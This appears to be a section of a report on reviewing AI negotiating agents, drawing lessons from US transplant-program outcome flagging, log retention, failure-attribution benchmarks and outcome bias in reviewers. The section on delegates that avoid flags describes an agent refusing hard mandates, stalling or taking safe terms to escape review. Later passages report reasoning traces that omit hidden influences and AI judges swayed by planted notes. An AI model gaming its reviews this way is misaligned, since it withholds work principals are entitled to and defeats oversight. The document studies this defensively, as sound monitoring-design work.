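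*Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (Shepherd, 2021) reports that the network's bylaws have included survival criteria since 1987. At first the criteria flagged programs in the bottom 5%. In 1992 the network began adjusting for risk, so that a program's expected number of deaths depends on its patients and donors. This is equivalent to correcting a benchmark for mileage and urgency.

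*Proposed Changes to the OPTN Transplant Program Outcomes Review System* (Waller, 2016) describes how the committee then handled flagged programs. It first sent the program a survey. If the answers and later results didn't satisfy the committee, it could send a longer survey, usually after about a year, with questions about every death and graft failure (loss of the transplanted organ). After that, it could hold an informal discussion, send peers to visit, and in extreme cases ask the program to stop operating. Once the committee released a program from review, it excluded that program from the next two rounds of flagging. Operators could copy this exclusion, because otherwise the same old failures can trigger a second review before a correction has had time to affect the results.

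Until 2014, the registry compared observed and expected deaths and graft failures over two and a half years, and repeated the comparison every six months. It flagged a program with at least ten transplants if the observed number met three conditions:

- It exceeded the expected number by more than three.
- It was more than 1.5 times the expected number.
- The probability of so many events by chance was below 5%.

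The condition that sets the threshold depends on the number of expected deaths. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a program with 2 expected deaths is flagged at 6 because of the first condition. A program with 8 expected deaths is flagged at 14, because 13 or more would happen by chance more than 5% of the time. A program with 40 expected deaths is flagged at 61 because of the ratio.

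For programs with fewer than ten transplants, a single death or graft failure was enough.

### Choosing among 57,915 rules

Salkowski, Snyder and colleagues (2014), in *A Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Bayesian Method for Identifying Underperforming Transplant Programs*, looked for a better rule. Their method estimates a range of plausible hazard ratios for each program, with a probability for each ratio. The hazard ratio is the program's rate of deaths or graft failures relative to the expected rate. A small program has little data, so its range stays wide and the evidence against it is rarely strong.

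Salkowski and colleagues considered rules with two parts. One part tests for strong evidence that a program is somewhat worse than expected, and the other for a modest chance that it is far worse. Each part uses a hazard ratio and a probability, and varying these four numbers gave 57,915 rules. They simulated patient deaths 2,500 times with every program performing as expected and 2,500 times with every program's death rate doubled, then applied every rule to each simulation.

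They penalized each rule 0.05 points for each percentage point by which its false-alarm rate differed from 5%, and 0.01 points for each percentage point by which its sensitivity fell short of 100%. The best rule flags a program if there is more than a 75% probability that its hazard ratio exceeds 1.2, or more than a 10% probability that it exceeds 2.5. It scored 283.0 (lower is better). The old rule scored 354.9 and ranked 11,987th.

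The penalty weights determine how much a missed poor program counts relative to an unnecessary review. If 50 of 1,000 programs are poor, one percentage point of false alarms is 9.5 programs, and five points of sensitivity is 2.5 programs. The scoring penalizes these equally, so a missed poor program counts only about four times as much as an unnecessary review. That seems low for a service where the failures are deaths. The scoring also penalizes a false-alarm rate below 5%, which makes sense only because Salkowski and colleagues wanted similar rates for small and large programs. An operator should choose weights based on how much each kind of error would harm it, as it would for a single deal.

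The exact numbers in the rule matter less. The next four rules scored between 283.1 and 283.6, so the optimum is about as flat as in the 10,000-deal example.

Of the 827 programs in the July 2012 reports, the new rule would have flagged 97, compared with 102 under the old one, but more of the flagged programs would have been large. Flags among programs with one to nine transplants fell from 54 to 15, and flags among those with 10 to 49 rose from 22 to 44.

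Salkowski and colleagues also checked the new rule against what the committee had done about programs flagged in 2007 and early 2008. They counted a flag as correct if the committee had taken some action, such as a peer visit or an informal discussion.

| Organ | False alarms under old rule | Still flagged by new rule | Correct flags under old rule | Still flagged by new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
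| Kidney | 82 | 41 | 73 | 70 |
| Liver | 51 | 18 | 38 | 27 |
| Heart | 56 | 24 | 43 | 25 |
| Lung | 21 | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Total | 210 | 95 | 172 | 137 |

The new rule would have removed 55% of the false alarms and lost 20% of the correct flags, raising the positive predictive value from 45% to 59%. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports the shares of false alarms that remained as the reductions. For liver, it gives 35%, but the reduction was 65%. *Improving the SRTR Methodology Used To Identify Potentially Underperforming Transplant Programs* (Salkowski, Edwards and colleagues, 2013), an earlier abstract, reported the same counts for a rule that used 1.25 instead of 1.2.

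This comparison covers only programs that the old rule flagged, so it can't show whether the new rule would catch poor programs that the old one missed. It also relies on the committee's decisions being correct. The registry adopted the new method in December 2014, but the committee kept the one-event rule for the smallest programs because some members feared overlooking them.

### How often the Medicare rule was wrong

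Starting in 2007, Medicare, the federal health insurer, applied the same three conditions. A program that met them in the latest report and in one of the previous four risked losing its Medicare funding.

Massie and Segev (2013), in *Rates of False Flagging Due to Statistical Artifact in CMS Evaluations*, simulated Medicare's flagging over nine overlapping periods of two and a half years each. When every center had the same underlying risk, 10.2% received at least one flag, ranging from 2.5% of low-volume centers to 16.2% of high-volume ones. Nine independent tests with a 5% error rate would have flagged 37% of centers. The simulated rate was probably lower because neighboring periods share most of their transplants and because a center also had to meet the two conditions on size.

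In a second simulation, Massie and Segev doubled the risk at 5% of centers. The rule flagged only 32% of these, and only 44% of the centers it flagged had doubled risk. When each center had its own level of risk, a flag was decent evidence that a center was below average (94% of flagged centers were worse than the median) but weak evidence that it was one of the worst (only 32% were among the worst 5%).

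The low sensitivity comes largely from the small number of deaths. Under the old rule, a program with 8 expected deaths and a doubled death rate has a 73% chance of being flagged in any one report. With 2 expected deaths, the chance is 21%. Prices are much more informative because every deal has one. An operator who pools rare events, such as disputes or breached limits, will have the same problem of low sensitivity as the registry, even with hundreds of deals.

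The length of follow-up also changes who gets flagged. *Significant Alteration in Transplant Center Performance Assessment with Extended Patient Follow Up* compared one year of follow-up with two and a half years for 822 kidney center evaluations. Both periods flagged 39 evaluations, the one-year period alone flagged another 26, and the longer period alone flagged another 20. Some problems with a delegate's deals also appear only after closing.

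Fine-grained rankings are even less stable. In Schold, Andreoni and colleagues' *As Clear as Mud*, 46% of kidney centers moved by at least two steps on a five-step rating within three years, while 15% changed category on the older three-step rating. An operator who ranks ten similar delegates by average score will see their positions change in much the same way.

### Avoiding risky transplants

A surgeon who worries about being flagged can turn down a frail patient or an older donor's kidney. Many people in the field believed programs were doing this, and several studies looked for it.

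Transplant volume fell at flagged programs. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume in the United States*, studied 203 kidney centers and found that 46 had significantly poor results at least once between 2007 and 2009. Volume at those centers fell by an average of 22.4 transplants, while volume at the others rose by 7.8. White, Zinsser and colleagues (2015) found that volume fell by 38% between 2006 and 2011 at programs that repeatedly failed Medicare's standards. Those programs' transplants of "expanded criteria" kidneys, which come from older or less healthy donors, fell by 55%.

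The steeper fall for riskier kidneys suggests that these programs became choosier, but White and colleagues found no national shift away from high-risk kidneys. *Analysis of Changes to Transplantation Practices in the Period Surrounding the Initiation* (2011), which Medicare commissioned from the University of Michigan Kidney Epidemiology and Cost Center, reached a similar result. The combined risk of donors and recipients rose by about 13% over the decade, with a similar pattern in flagged and unflagged programs. However, programs flagged in both of the study's periods cut expanded criteria kidneys from 10% of their transplants in 2007 to 8% in 2010.

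Ouayogodé (2019) found that low-performing centers lost 12% of their transplants relative to average ones, and that high-performing centers gained only part of that volume. New waiting-list registrations at the low performers fell by 15%. Their graft failure rates also fell, which could mean better care or lower-risk patients. All these studies are observational, and a flagged program may also lose volume because insurers and referring doctors send patients elsewhere. The evidence that flagged programs shrank is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they selected safer cases.

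Kasiske, Salkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Potential Implications of Recent and Proposed Changes in the Regulatory Oversight*, argued that transplant programs had no reason to avoid risky cases. Risk adjustment raises the expected number of failures for a program that takes them, and earlier research had found no relationship between a program's number of high-risk transplants and its overall evaluation. They added that a fall in volume at a poorly performing program may do no harm if a better one treats the same patients.

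They also rejected a proposal to exempt high-risk transplants from the statistics. If kidneys in the riskiest 15% no longer counted, programs might avoid the next riskiest group, which would then look worst. These replies are persuasive about risks that the registry measures but weaker for risks it doesn't record. A program that distrusts the adjustment may also turn patients away even if the adjustment works.

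### Looser thresholds and new measures

In May 2016, Medicare raised the ratio that put a program's funding at risk from 1.5 to 1.85. It was concerned that programs were avoiding usable organs, and argued that better survival nationally had made the standard harder to meet. Kasiske and colleagues replied that better survival makes the standard easier to meet, because it lowers the number of expected deaths, and a program with few expected deaths needs a higher ratio to be flagged.

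The committee considered a different change. It would have reviewed every program with extreme results, a random half of those with moderately poor ones, and a random tenth of the rest that were worse than expected. The idea was partly to make review feel routine. Kasiske and colleagues simulated all the rules, and these are their results when a poor program is one with a hazard ratio above 1.5:

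| Rule | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, ratio above 1.5 | 34.6% | 62.2% |
| Medicare, ratio above 1.85 | 28.7% | 73.0% |
| Committee's 2014 rule | 43.9% | 56.5% |
| Proposed random tiers | 36.5% | 49.1% |

Medicare's change led to fewer false alarms but more missed failures. The random tiers did worse than the committee's existing rule on both measures, because they triggered reviews of programs that were barely below average while worse ones went unreviewed. The committee dropped the plan after public comment.

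Medicare later stopped requiring transplant programs to meet survival standards to renew their approval. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons welcomed the change in *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019). Critics had warned that it would weaken the government's authority over unsafe programs, according to KFF Health News' *CMS Targets Regulation That Penalizes Hospitals If Too Many Patients Die*. Medicare's manual for inspectors, *The Standard Organ Transplant Program Survey Protocol* (May 2026), still lists outcome requirements only for initial approval.

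The committee kept its reviews but changed what it measured. The surgeons' society wanted a fixed floor with no risk adjustment, such as a review only if one-year survival dropped below 90%. The committee answered that a floor would increase caution, because the easiest way to stay above it is to refuse difficult cases. In December 2021 the network's board instead approved four risk-adjusted measures. Two cover graft survival, in the first 90 days and over the rest of the first year. The other two are deaths among patients still waiting for a transplant and how often a program accepts the organs it is offered.

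The acceptance measure targets avoidance directly. SRTR's *For Transplant Center Professionals* gives the formula as (acceptances + 2)/(expected acceptances + 2). The measure counts only offers of organs that some program eventually accepted. A program that accepts 1 organ when the registry expected 10 has a ratio of 3/12, or 0.25. The added 2s protect small programs, so one that accepts none when the registry expected 1 still has a ratio of 0.67. The committee reviews a program if its ratio for adult patients is more likely than not below 0.30.

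For adult graft survival, the committee now reviews a program when there is a better-than-even chance that its hazard ratio exceeds 2.25, a threshold it raised from 1.75 in March 2025. Programs between the two values fall into a "yellow zone", where they receive advice but don't have to respond. The registry also produces CUSUM charts for offer acceptance and graft failure. The Alliance (2024), an organ donation group, covered these charts in training for transplant staff.

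*Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview* (Schnellinger and Shepherd, 2025) reports that the rules flagged 63 of 731 active transplant programs, or 8.6%, in July 2025. More programs were flagged for turning down organ offers (25) than for poor graft survival (18 across two measures), and deaths before transplant accounted for 21.

Medicare has moved toward payment incentives, and a newer model assesses the performance of kidney transplant hospitals. In June 2026, Medicare raised the model's minimum volume from 11 to 15 transplants in each of three baseline years (*Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access*, Federal Register, 2026).

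### Delegates that avoid flags

A delegate's provider may train it on review findings or keep whichever version is flagged least often. Either practice can produce the caution that critics saw in transplant programs, even though a delegate has no reputation to protect.

A delegate can avoid flags by refusing hard mandates. Suppose one in five mandates is harder than the benchmark allows for, and a competent delegate scores −0.8 on those. A delegate that takes every mandate averages −0.16, so the 39-deal test flags it about a quarter of the time even though its process is sound. A delegate that refuses the hard ones, or stalls until the counterpart leaves, lowers that rate to 5%.

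A delegate can also draw fewer flags by settling for safe terms. Suppose one delegate bargains hard and averages +0.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4, while a second takes the first reasonable offer and averages −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The single-deal threshold of −1.38 flags 12% of the first delegate's deals and 0.5% of the second's. An operator who kept the delegate with fewer flags would lose an average of 0.4 standard deviations per deal, the same 2% of the price as before.

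The 39-deal test doesn't help here, because it flags the second delegate only about 2% of the time. The operator would have to compare the two delegates directly. If it randomly assigned similar mandates to both, 86 deals each would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

For refusals, the operator can adapt the acceptance formula. The operator would count the mandates a delegate closed, estimate how many a competent one would have closed, add 2 to each number, and divide the first by the second. A delegate that closes 4 mandates when the operator expected 20 has a ratio of 6/22, or 0.27, which would merit a review. As with organs, a refusal should count only if there is evidence that a deal was possible.

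Correcting the benchmark more accurately for a mandate's difficulty would reduce the reward for refusing hard mandates. This may work better on delegates than on doctors, who can avoid a risky patient because of a mistaken belief about the statistics. A delegate is trained on the flags it actually receives, so it gains nothing by refusing a hard mandate if the benchmark fully allows for the difficulty. But a delegate can also learn to exploit gaps in the corrections that no one has noticed, and the operator should look for these gaps in the mandates its delegate turns down.

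## Reconstructing how the delegate decided

Once a trigger fires, a reviewer has to work out how the delegate reached its decision, and can use only what the operator saved beforehand. The operator can't predict which deals a trigger will flag, so it has to keep a record of every deal.

### The record to keep

| What to save | What a reviewer can establish with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's instructions and any changes to them | What the delegate had to achieve and what it had to avoid | Reveals the principal's limit and needs |
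| Model version, settings and system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | Which delegate made the decision, and how to run it again | May expose the provider's trade secrets |
| Every message to and from the counterpart | What each side disclosed, claimed or promised | Contains the counterpart's personal details |
| Tool calls and their full results | What the delegate looked up and what evidence it had | Web pages and screenshots take the most space |
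| Offers made, received or considered | Which deals were available, and whether the delegate refused a better one | Little beyond the cost of the messages |
| Approvals | Whether the principal agreed to unusual terms or a higher limit | Identifies the person who approved |
| Time stamps | The order of events | Reveals when people work and shop |
| The model's written reasoning | Possible explanations to test | May repeat any private detail the model has read |

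Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping by default the complete inputs and outputs of both the model and the software around it. The software matters because it can change what the model receives. If a search returns five car prices but the software passes on only two, a reviewer who looks only at the search results will blame the delegate for ignoring prices it never received.

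*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that incomplete logs make it harder to find where an agent went wrong. The study had language models look for the decisive step in 220 failed agent runs. An AI agent that could search the logs found it 30% of the time with full logs, but only 17% of the time when the logs left out the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

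Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, planted faults in simulated workflows. With full logs, five frontier models located the origin of the fault in 34% to 97% of cases. With only metadata, such as event types and statuses, they still detected nearly every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. The drop is partly by design, because the metadata left out the wrong reference that was the main evidence of each fault. But an operator who keeps prices and times and deletes the messages would have much the same problem, because outcomes could still trigger a review but the review would rarely find where the fault began. When a log fitted two origins equally well, two of the five models still named a single origin every time, even when prompted to check the evidence first.

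Text logs take little space. A log of 5,000 tokens is roughly 20 kilobytes, so logs of 10,000 deals fill about 200 megabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, since the log holds the principal's limit and details of a counterpart who may not know that anyone is keeping a record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that more detailed logs are more useful but cost more, take more expertise to analyze and raise more privacy concerns. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting logs in routine incident reports and keeping complete copies for investigators.

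They also propose a default retention period that the operator extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that can take actions such as making purchases from a user's account. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its policies. Thirty days is too short for some triggers. Detecting a 2% overpayment takes 39 deals, so a delegate that closes one deal a week would need 39 weeks, and by then only about four of the logs would remain. The operator should therefore set a retention period long enough for its slowest trigger. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so they must keep their own logs if they want reviews.

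### Reviewing the used-car deal

Suppose the principal who needed a car within a week set a limit of $24,000 and told the delegate to get the best price it could and to keep the limit private. The delegate searched for recent sales and found five, at $15,400 to $21,300. It then asked a dealer for a price, and the dealer asked about the budget. At turn 3, the delegate replied that it could pay up to $24,000. The dealer offered the car at $22,900 and remarked that this was well within the budget. The delegate asked for a lower price but didn't name a figure. The dealer came down to $21,500, and the delegate accepted at turn 7. The delegate never mentioned the recent sales. The price was $2,500 above the benchmark, so the screen flagged the deal.

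The reviewer first establishes the timeline from server timestamps, not from the delegate's own account. The order of events can decide the case. If the principal asked for secrecy only after turn 3, the delegate broke no instruction by naming the limit.

Next, the reviewer writes down what information the delegate had at each turn. At turn 3 it had its limit and the five sale prices, but not the lowest price the dealer would take. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, similarly label a step an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. The reviewer should also note what information the delegate could easily have obtained, such as other dealers' prices.

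Reconstructing the decision helps classify the fault. Ezell and colleagues separate errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. For example, more searching would help a delegate that never received the sale prices, but not one that received them and didn't use them.

The reviewer then looks for the decisive turn, which depends on how "decisive" is defined. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success, and chooses the earliest if there are several. Under this definition, the decisive turn is turn 3 if keeping the limit private would have led to a fair price. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which is turn 7 because until then the delegate could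 still have quoted the recent sales or walked away. The reviewer should record both turns, since an operator given only turn 3 might correct the disclosure but not the weak bargaining.

For each of these turns, the reviewer lists the options open to the delegate at that moment. At turn 3 it could have declined to give a budget, or made an opening offer based on the recent sales. Opening first might have helped. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models and found lower average prices when the buyer made the first offer. At turn 7 the delegate could have quoted the sales or tried other dealers, since it had most of the week left. The reviewer leaves out a cheaper car that came on the market two days later.

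Finally, the reviewer compares each choice with the instructions. The delegate broke an instruction at turn 3 by revealing the limit. At turn 7 it stayed within the limit but had made little effort to get the best price.

The timeline alone doesn't prove that the disclosure raised the price. The dealer might have asked $22,900 anyway. A delegate that kept the limit private might also have settled at $21,500, since Zhu and colleagues saw buyers with generous budgets settle early. The evidence on anchoring is mixed. In the *MERIT* tests, higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, opening offers were more weakly related to the final terms when the seller opened, as the dealer did here, than when the buyer did.

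### How far to trust the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the delegate wrote before turn 7 that $21,500 was $2,500 under the limit and that the car met every requirement. That suggests the generous budget led it to settle early, but the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the choice.

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Its own test of 12 open-weight models found rates from 40% to 90%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The measurement is uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 13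 percentage points apart.

The rate also depends on which text a reviewer reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who saves only the messages a delegate sends would lose most of this evidence.

Even when the reasoning mentions the right factors, a reader may not be able to tell which of them mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took math solutions by small Qwen3 models and regenerated the rest of each solution 50 times from every step. In one solution, two self-checks read much alike, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the same final answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that read the text identified influential steps better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum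 that the noise in the data allowed.

The reasoning is therefore useful mainly for suggesting explanations to test. If the delegate wrote that naming the limit would speed up the deal, the reviewer can test that explanation. The dealer's remark about the budget may have influenced the delegate even if it never mentioned the remark.

### How well people and models find the decisive step

Much of the research on this question builds on Who&When, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 with 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The best methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues later found that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of these failures from the logs,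 which lack the agents' inputs.

Accuracy on the same runs has since risen a great deal. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the error back to its source. This method found the exact step in 52.7% of runs and came within three steps in 71.7%. The same model found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs when given the whole log in a single prompt, so the method accounts for most of the improvement.

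*DeFA* also scored 80.3% on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but there the researchers had planted the errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that judged each step by its words alone, without comparing it with the rest of the run. It still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's systems. Planted errors evidently have telltale wording, so an operator who tests a reviewer on planted faults should include some natural ones.

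Finding the step where an agent went wrong is still difficult in long runs with natural errors. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 such runs, averaging 156 steps. Its best method found the exact step 24.1% of the time, and about 30% with stronger models on a smaller sample. Pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Human agreement was 86% in *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers. Its annotators learned to start from the visible failure and trace backward to the earliest mistake, and reviewers of negotiation logs could do the same.

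A seven-turn car purchase should be easier to analyze than a run of 156 steps. But these benchmarks mostly cover tasks such as coding, web research and travel planning, so they give only a rough idea of accuracy on negotiation logs.

### Re-sampling the decision

A reviewer can also run the delegate again from the saved context. To examine turn 3, the reviewer restores exactly what the model had received, including the system prompt and the search results. The same model, with the same settings, then generates its reasoning and reply 50 times. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues for this approach in general, because one written trace is not enough to explain a decision when the model could have produced many others.

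Suppose 40 of the 50 replies reveal the limit. The true rate is then probably between 67% and 89%, so the delegate does this regularly and has probably done it in other deals too. If none of the 50 replies reveals the limit, the original reply was a rare one, but the true rate could still be as high as 6%. That would mean up to 600 disclosures in 10,000 similar deals, so even a rare fault may need correcting.

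The reviewer can also change part of the context. If the system prompt told the delegate to answer every question fully, the reviewer can delete that instruction and repeat the test. A large fall in disclosures would show that the instruction was a major cause of them.

To measure how much the principal lost through the disclosure, the reviewer has to continue the negotiation to the end many times, not just repeat one turn. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with coding agents. They restarted an agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each. They also asked four frontier models to mark the first mistake in each run. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. In 30 of the 47 runs,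 no single step accounted for most of the loss. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

These results are weaker evidence against reading logs than they appear, because the method compares each step with the agent's own average behavior. If an agent always makes the same mistake, its chance of success is already low before the mistake and does not fall when it occurs.

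The same would happen with the car. Suppose simulated negotiations end at an average of $21,300 after the delegate reveals the limit and $19,700 after it declines to. If the delegate reveals the limit 80% of the time, simulations started just before turn 3 average $20,980, so the disclosure seems to add only $320. If the reviewer instead replaces turn 3 with a refusal and compares the outcomes, the difference is $1,600. With a standard deviation of $950, 20 runs of each version would measure that difference to within about $600. *TrajAudit* (2026) used this kind of replacement to check human labels on coding runs. The annotators corrected the faulty step, and the agent continued from there.

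Re-sampling has practical limits. Shen and colleagues could exactly restore only 70 of 94 coding runs, even though they ran the agents in sealed software environments. Their method used an average of 331 restarts per failure, but when they simulated the search with known answers, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. It was better at finding the point after which the agent had almost no chance of success. Chen and colleagues found that re-running agents raised the accuracy of step labels only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

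A provider may also have retired the model by the time a complaint arrives, and investigators would learn little about the delegate that bought the car from a newer model's replies. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators access to the version involved when an incident is serious enough.

The dealer is harder to reproduce than the delegate. Reviewers can repeat turn 3 from the saved context alone, but to continue to a final price they need a person or another model to play the dealer. If that model failed to exploit the disclosed limit, as Liu found many do, the disclosure would look less costly than it was.

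## Judging the decision without being swayed by the result

A reviewer who opens the used-car log already suspects a bad deal, because only deals that set off a trigger reach the queue. Knowing this can cause hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it. The reviewer might think it was obvious that the dealer would take less than $21,500. Knowing this can also cause outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, so the reviewer might call the bargaining poor just because the price was high.

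A bad price is evidence of a fault, which is why the trigger uses it, but a reviewer can easily count it twice. In the 10,000-deal example, the 25% chance that a deal scoring −2.63 is faulty already includes the score's likelihood ratio of about 17. A reviewer who starts at 25% and treats the price as new evidence multiplies the odds by 17 again and reaches about 85% before reading any messages.

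### Experiments on human reviewers

In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people rated other people's medical decisions and monetary gambles. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when things turned out well. Those who were asked whether they should consider the result felt they shouldn't, but did anyway.

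Experts have the same bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, collected 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Then 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient was harmed, so the reviewers responded to how bad the result was and not only to whether it was bad. A deal that scores −4 will probably get a harsher review than one that scores −1.5, even if the delegate did the same things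 in both.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in Rotterdam six written cases. In each one the trainee settled on a diagnosis without considering or testing for a plausible alternative. The patient recovered in one version and came to harm in the other. Supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the result alone turned a pass into a fail.

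About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written feedback concerned the process, so a report that discusses only the delegate's choices can still be biased by the price. The supervisors scored each trainee again after writing their feedback, but this made no significant difference. Since the trainee made the same mistake in both versions, the bias may partly have been leniency when the patient recovered. A reviewer might be similarly lenient with the delegate that revealed the florist's limit to the emigrating seller.

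The bias may be weaker when the decision was clearly good. In *Using case vignettes*, 191 acute care doctors rated four cases with varying outcomes. A bad outcome lowered the ratings in three cases but had no effect in the fourth, a headache case that the researchers wrote to show excellent care. One case is weak evidence, and many flagged negotiations will involve debatable choices, where the study found a strong bias.

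### The same bias in language models

Using an AI reviewer may not avoid the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of whether other agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing software. The judges could run code and inspect the finished work. The researchers then added a sentence saying that an expert had already screened the run and reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. This note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10%. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success.

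In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Both models also reversed more often in runs where they investigated for longer, so asking for a more thorough review may not help.

A trigger is a note of this kind, and it is wrong about most of the deals it flags. In the 10,000-deal example, the best threshold flags 928 deals, of which 819 are sound. After such a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts. If news of the flag had the same effect on an AI reviewer, it would wrongly fault about 147 of the sound deals, more than the 109 faulty deals in the queue.

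Brown and colleagues reduced the rate from 18% to 5% with a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable. In the example, that would leave about 41 wrong findings. But the warning also made the model less likely to accept a correct note. When Sonnet's own verdict was wrong, a correct note fixed it 30% of the time without the warning and only 12% with it. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers knew what kind of note they were warning against.

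Sonnet also reacted much more strongly to a claim in the note that a particular error was present than to a request to check for it. An operator should therefore ask whether the delegate disclosed its limit, and not mention that the deal failed a screen.

Other remedies have done poorly. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how an earlier score influences a judge and found that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect on the task tested. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) examined whether models become less biased when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. Across 45 preregistered tests, covering hindsight and several other biases, only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. Jhang also cites work that distinguishes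 telling a model to ignore information from withholding it. The evidence on both people and models suggests that withholding information is safer than telling a judge to ignore it.

### Morbidity and mortality conferences

Hospitals have been reviewing bad results for more than a century. In the early 1900s Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, began publishing each surgeon's results on "end-result cards". Colleagues fiercely opposed this, but it influenced the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting where doctors discuss deaths and complications. US residency programs have had to hold such reviews since 1983.

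Traditionally, one doctor picked a few deaths to discuss at a morbidity and mortality conference, with no set criteria. Churchill, Murphy and Smith (2020), in *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, found broad support for drawing cases from a mandatory reporting system instead, with a preference for preventable failures and near misses. One proposal they describe sorts cases by whether they succeeded or failed and whether anyone expected that result. The conference then discusses unexpected successes as well as unexpected failures, much like the cases a two-tailed trigger would select.

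Surgeons at Leiden University Medical Center review every patient discharged in the past week, including those who did well. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023) report in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* that this seems to make the surgical teams more aware of how often care goes right.

A typical conference begins with a short summary of the case, which the group then discusses using a fixed framework. A common tool is the fishbone diagram, which sorts causes into people, policy, procedure, equipment, environment and other. The group then agrees on changes, preferably with a named person and a deadline for each. Some hospitals spend the first five or ten minutes of the next meeting checking progress, but many go straight to the next case.

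Reformers have made slow progress in shifting attention from individual doctors to the systems around them. De Vos and colleagues describe a pediatric surgery department that restructured its conference for this purpose and still classed 79% of failures as individual, down from nearly all.

*Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* (Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) recommends keeping case reviews separate from any assessment of individual doctors. An early focus on one person can distract reviewers from defects in the system, and it discourages staff from reporting problems. Similarly, if a review of an AI delegate also decides whether its provider pays a penalty, the provider has a reason to hold back logs. An operator could establish the cause in one review and settle the penalty in another.

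There is little evidence that the conferences work. *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) is a literature review that found seven studies of conferences bringing together several professions or specialties involved in surgery. None of the studies had a control group. One hospital's cardiac surgery rating rose from one star to three after it introduced the conferences, but they were part of a wider improvement project.

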